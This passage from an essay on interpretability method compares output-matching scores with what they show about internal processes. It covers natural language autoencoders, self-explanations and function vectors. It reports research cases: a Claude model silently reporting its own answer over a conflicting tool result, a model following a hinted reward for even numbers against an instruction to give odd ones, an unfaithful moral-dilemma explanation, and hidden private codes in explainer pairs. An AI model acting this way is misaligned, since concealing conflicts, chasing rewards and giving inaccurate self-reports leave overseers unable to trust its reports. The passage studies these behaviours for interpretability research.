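The second executor should be fixed in advance, because trying several and reporting the most favourable one extends the search for a high score. Optimising for a different model can also change which model looks best. Sadjoli and colleagues ranked five models on eight datasets before and after optimising the instructions for each model. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was only 0.23, though they didn't repeat the optimisation, so chance may explain some of the changes.

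Fluency constraints and length limits take little effort to apply, and they remove unreadable prompts and most long lists of leaked examples. They wouldn't have stopped the false claim in Web of Lies, "Never answer unknown", which is fluent and shorter than an accurate account of when "unknown" is right. A strict length limit would therefore favour the false claim.

Discriminating inputs work much better against a claim like this. In the invented puzzle example, the executor that gives up easily scored 80% with the true description and 85% with the false one. If "unknown" were the right answer to half the puzzles, the same success rates would give about 89% for the true description and 47% for the false one. The researcher has to keep these puzzles out of the search, because an optimiser with access to them may add an exception for each one.

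The easiest way to catch the claim is to have a person read it and check the answer key, where some answers are "unknown". It's worth reading the ten highest-scoring descriptions, not just the winner. If several state incompatible rules and score nearly the same, the search hasn't established which rule is right.

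## What matching outputs shows about how the model works

No search or test set can separate two descriptions that call for the same output on every input. Suppose a model reads whole numbers in ordinary decimal digits and answers yes or no, and both of these descriptions reproduce its answers perfectly:

- "Answer yes if the number is even."
- "Answer yes if the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8."

Both descriptions correctly state which output belongs to which input, but as accounts of how the model works, they name different computations. The last-digit rule requires looking at one digit. "The number is even" suggests a test of divisibility by two, such as halving the number, dropping any fraction, doubling the result and checking whether it equals the original. For 134 this gives 67 and then 134, so the answer is yes. For 137 it gives 68 and then 136, so the answer is no.

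### The argument from outputs to process

The case against inferring a process from a score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The score depends only on outputs.
2. Different processes can produce the same outputs.
3. The score therefore can't show which of those processes the model uses.

Premise 1 follows from the formula for S(d), which compares the executor's outputs with the described model's. If a researcher replaces a model that halves numbers with one that reads the last digit, the target outputs stay the same, so every description keeps its score.

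The two descriptions can still score differently. An executor might make mistakes when halving 30-digit numbers but read their last digits reliably, so the last-digit description could score 99% and the halving description 90%. But the gap would be the same whichever process the described model uses, so it is evidence only about the executor.

The two ways of testing for evenness are enough to establish premise 2, but a possible alternative may be very unlikely in practice. A model could store every sum in a table for numbers below 100, but there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, far more than any current network could store one by one. A model that correctly adds a large random sample of these pairs almost certainly isn't using a table, though it could still be adding one digit at a time or in blocks of three.

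A model's outputs rule out every process that would have produced different outputs, and facts about the model's size or training can make some of the remaining processes implausible. The score doesn't help any further in choosing among those that are left.

### Counting more things as outputs

One reply is that a researcher can observe much more than a yes or no.

Response times can help distinguish between the methods people use. For example, halving a 30-digit number to check whether it is even takes longer than looking at its last digit. Response times are less useful for a language model that answers in one word, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for all inputs of the same length.

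The model's errors are outputs too, so a score against its own answers counts them. If the model fails more often on long numbers, that is some evidence for the halving description. But then neither description reproduces the model's outputs perfectly, so the original puzzle no longer applies.

Unusual inputs can also distinguish the two rules, which are equivalent only for some ways of writing numbers. The word "fourteen" has no last digit, and in base three the number four is even but is written 11, which ends in 1. A correct answer to "fourteen" still wouldn't show which rule the model uses, because the model might convert the word to 14 and then use the last digit.

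The strongest version of the reply uses interventions. Suppose a researcher finds an internal state that seems to hold the number 67 while the model is processing 134. If the model is halving and doubling, changing that state to 68 should change the answer from yes to no, because doubling 68 gives 136. If the model is reading the last digit, the answer should stay the same. The researcher has to choose the state carefully, because changing the model's record of the last digit from 4 to 7 would produce a no under either process.

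*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital. It isn't conclusive, because the features came from a second model trained to imitate the first, although the researchers measured the effect on the original. The method also takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

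Interventions don't refute premise 1, because S(d) doesn't include their results. Those results could be used in a different score, in which the executor predicts what the model will output after a specified internal change. Šekrst and Geld propose something close to this, where a claim about an internal state gets credit in proportion to the predictions it gets right. An ordinary task description would score badly, since it contains nothing about internal states. This score also couldn't distinguish two processes that agree under every intervention anyone has tried.

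### Text that identifies an activation

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is about the *natural language autoencoder*, a method with a similar gap between what its score measures and what people want to learn from it. The method uses one language model to turn an activation (the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state at one point in a text) into a short English explanation, and another to turn the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for bringing the rebuilt activation close to the original.

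In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs for three Claude models. They measured success as the fraction by which a pair reduced reconstruction error compared with always guessing the average activation. The pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that an explanation can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Their example is an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second model may need only the list of words to rebuild the activation. If someone replaces the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation, regardless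 of whether the claim is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They recommend treating explanations as hypotheses, and they point out in defence that several have passed independent checks.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate method for tracing the influence of internal features supported this. The output alone couldn't show whether Claude had used an earlier answer or redone the sum after seeing 492.

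The researchers also intervened on the model by editing explanations. They asked Claude for an odd number, but its system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's internal state. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so this is better evidence than a similar experiment in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered a rhyme about half the time. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers report that it didn't seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

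Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out a state that affected the choice. They argue that this state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three could respond to the edit in the same way. Whichever it is, the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. That score is easy to overinterpret, especially since Anthropic subtitled its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

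Tests of individual claims support the distinction between identifying and describing an activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructing model from one publicly released pair as a judge. An explanation of the right activation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is weak evidence that the judge does better than chance. The false claims were about the conversation that the model being explained had read, so the experiment didn't test claims about that model's reasoning.

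Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of the changes detectably affected reconstruction. The test misses many claims that do affect it, so the true share is probably higher.

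Dingeto also trained pairs on artificial data and found that they developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of this wording that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The released pairs seem less prone to this, since Denamganaï and, separately, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations did little damage.

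A task description can make a false claim about the model's process without losing execution accuracy. Suppose a description reads, "Answer yes if the number is even, which the model checks by halving it." An executor that can already recognise even numbers will give the same answers with or without the last clause, so the score won't drop if the model actually checks the last digit.

Execution directly tests a description's claims about outputs. If a description leaves 8 out of the list of last digits, any number ending in 8 exposes the mistake. A task description also has to work on new inputs, while an explanation of an activation only has to pick out one internal state. The describer and executor are also less likely to share a private code, because most of the executors in these studies were not trained together with the describer. A description can still identify a task without describing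 it if the executor already knows the task. For example, "Do task 14 from the benchmark" could score 100% with an executor that has memorised the benchmark, though most readers would learn nothing from it.

### What self-explanations add

Mayne and colleagues got a more positive result when they tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help predict the models' answers to similar questions. The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

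For most of these, the researchers took the second question from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This avoids the medically inconsistent patients that artificial edits can create. Because two features can change together, an explanation has to help with combinations of features as well as single changes.

Five language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations from all 18 models under test raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models under test didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of only 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with that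 model's explanations.

The researchers tested whether the explanations contained self-knowledge by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
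| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Access to a model's own written reasoning might account for some of the advantage, but the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too. Still, other models' explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of it came from information an outsider could supply.

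The results are good evidence that self-explanations contain some correct information about a model's behaviour, including information specific to that model. They are weaker evidence that the model observes how it reaches its answers. If a model has learned to treat age as important in heart disease, that association could influence both its diagnosis and its explanation, even if the explanation doesn't draw on any record of how the model reached the diagnosis.

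A description can help predict how a patient's age affects a model's diagnosis without showing how the model reaches that diagnosis. One model might add up a score for each symptom, while another compares the patient with typical cases. If both change their diagnosis for the same patients when the age changes, the description "I gave weight to the patient's age" will help predict either model.

Average gains can also hide serious failures. For about 5–15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the explanation was wrong even about the model's behaviour.

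### Whether the executor does the same task internally

An executor that reproduces the described model's outputs may not produce them by the same internal process. Davidson and colleagues found that even a single model uses partly separate mechanisms for solved examples and for instructions.

To have a model name a country's capital, the researchers used one prompt with solved examples and another with an instruction. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and averaged each attention head's activity across them. They then inserted each head's average activity into an uninformative prompt and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They added together the averages from the 20 most effective heads to produce a *function vector*, which can make the model do the task without examples or instructions. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy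 from below 20% to above 50%.

The two lists of 20 heads share only four to seven, but two random sets of 20 from the hundreds of heads in these models would share fewer than one on average. Heads found with instructions usually worked better with activity from examples than heads found with examples did with activity from instructions, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt don't simply activate one common mechanism.

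The difference may be mainly in how the model works out which task to do. A function vector represents the task, not the answer, so the model could identify "name the capital" one way from examples and another way from instructions, then retrieve "Cairo" for Egypt in the same way. Consistent with this, the shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their activity was also more similar for examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues didn't find a common representation, but they note that this doesn't prove there isn't one. They also tested small models on simple tasks.

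If one model can reach the same answers in partly different ways, there is even less reason to assume that a separate executor works like the described model. This matters if a researcher wants to study the executor instead of the described model's internals, but it doesn't affect execution accuracy, which requires only the right outputs. An executor following description B might search each review for words about money, while the review classifier might detect price through a broader feature, such as whether the review discusses value. The researcher has to examine the classifier itself to find out how it detects price.
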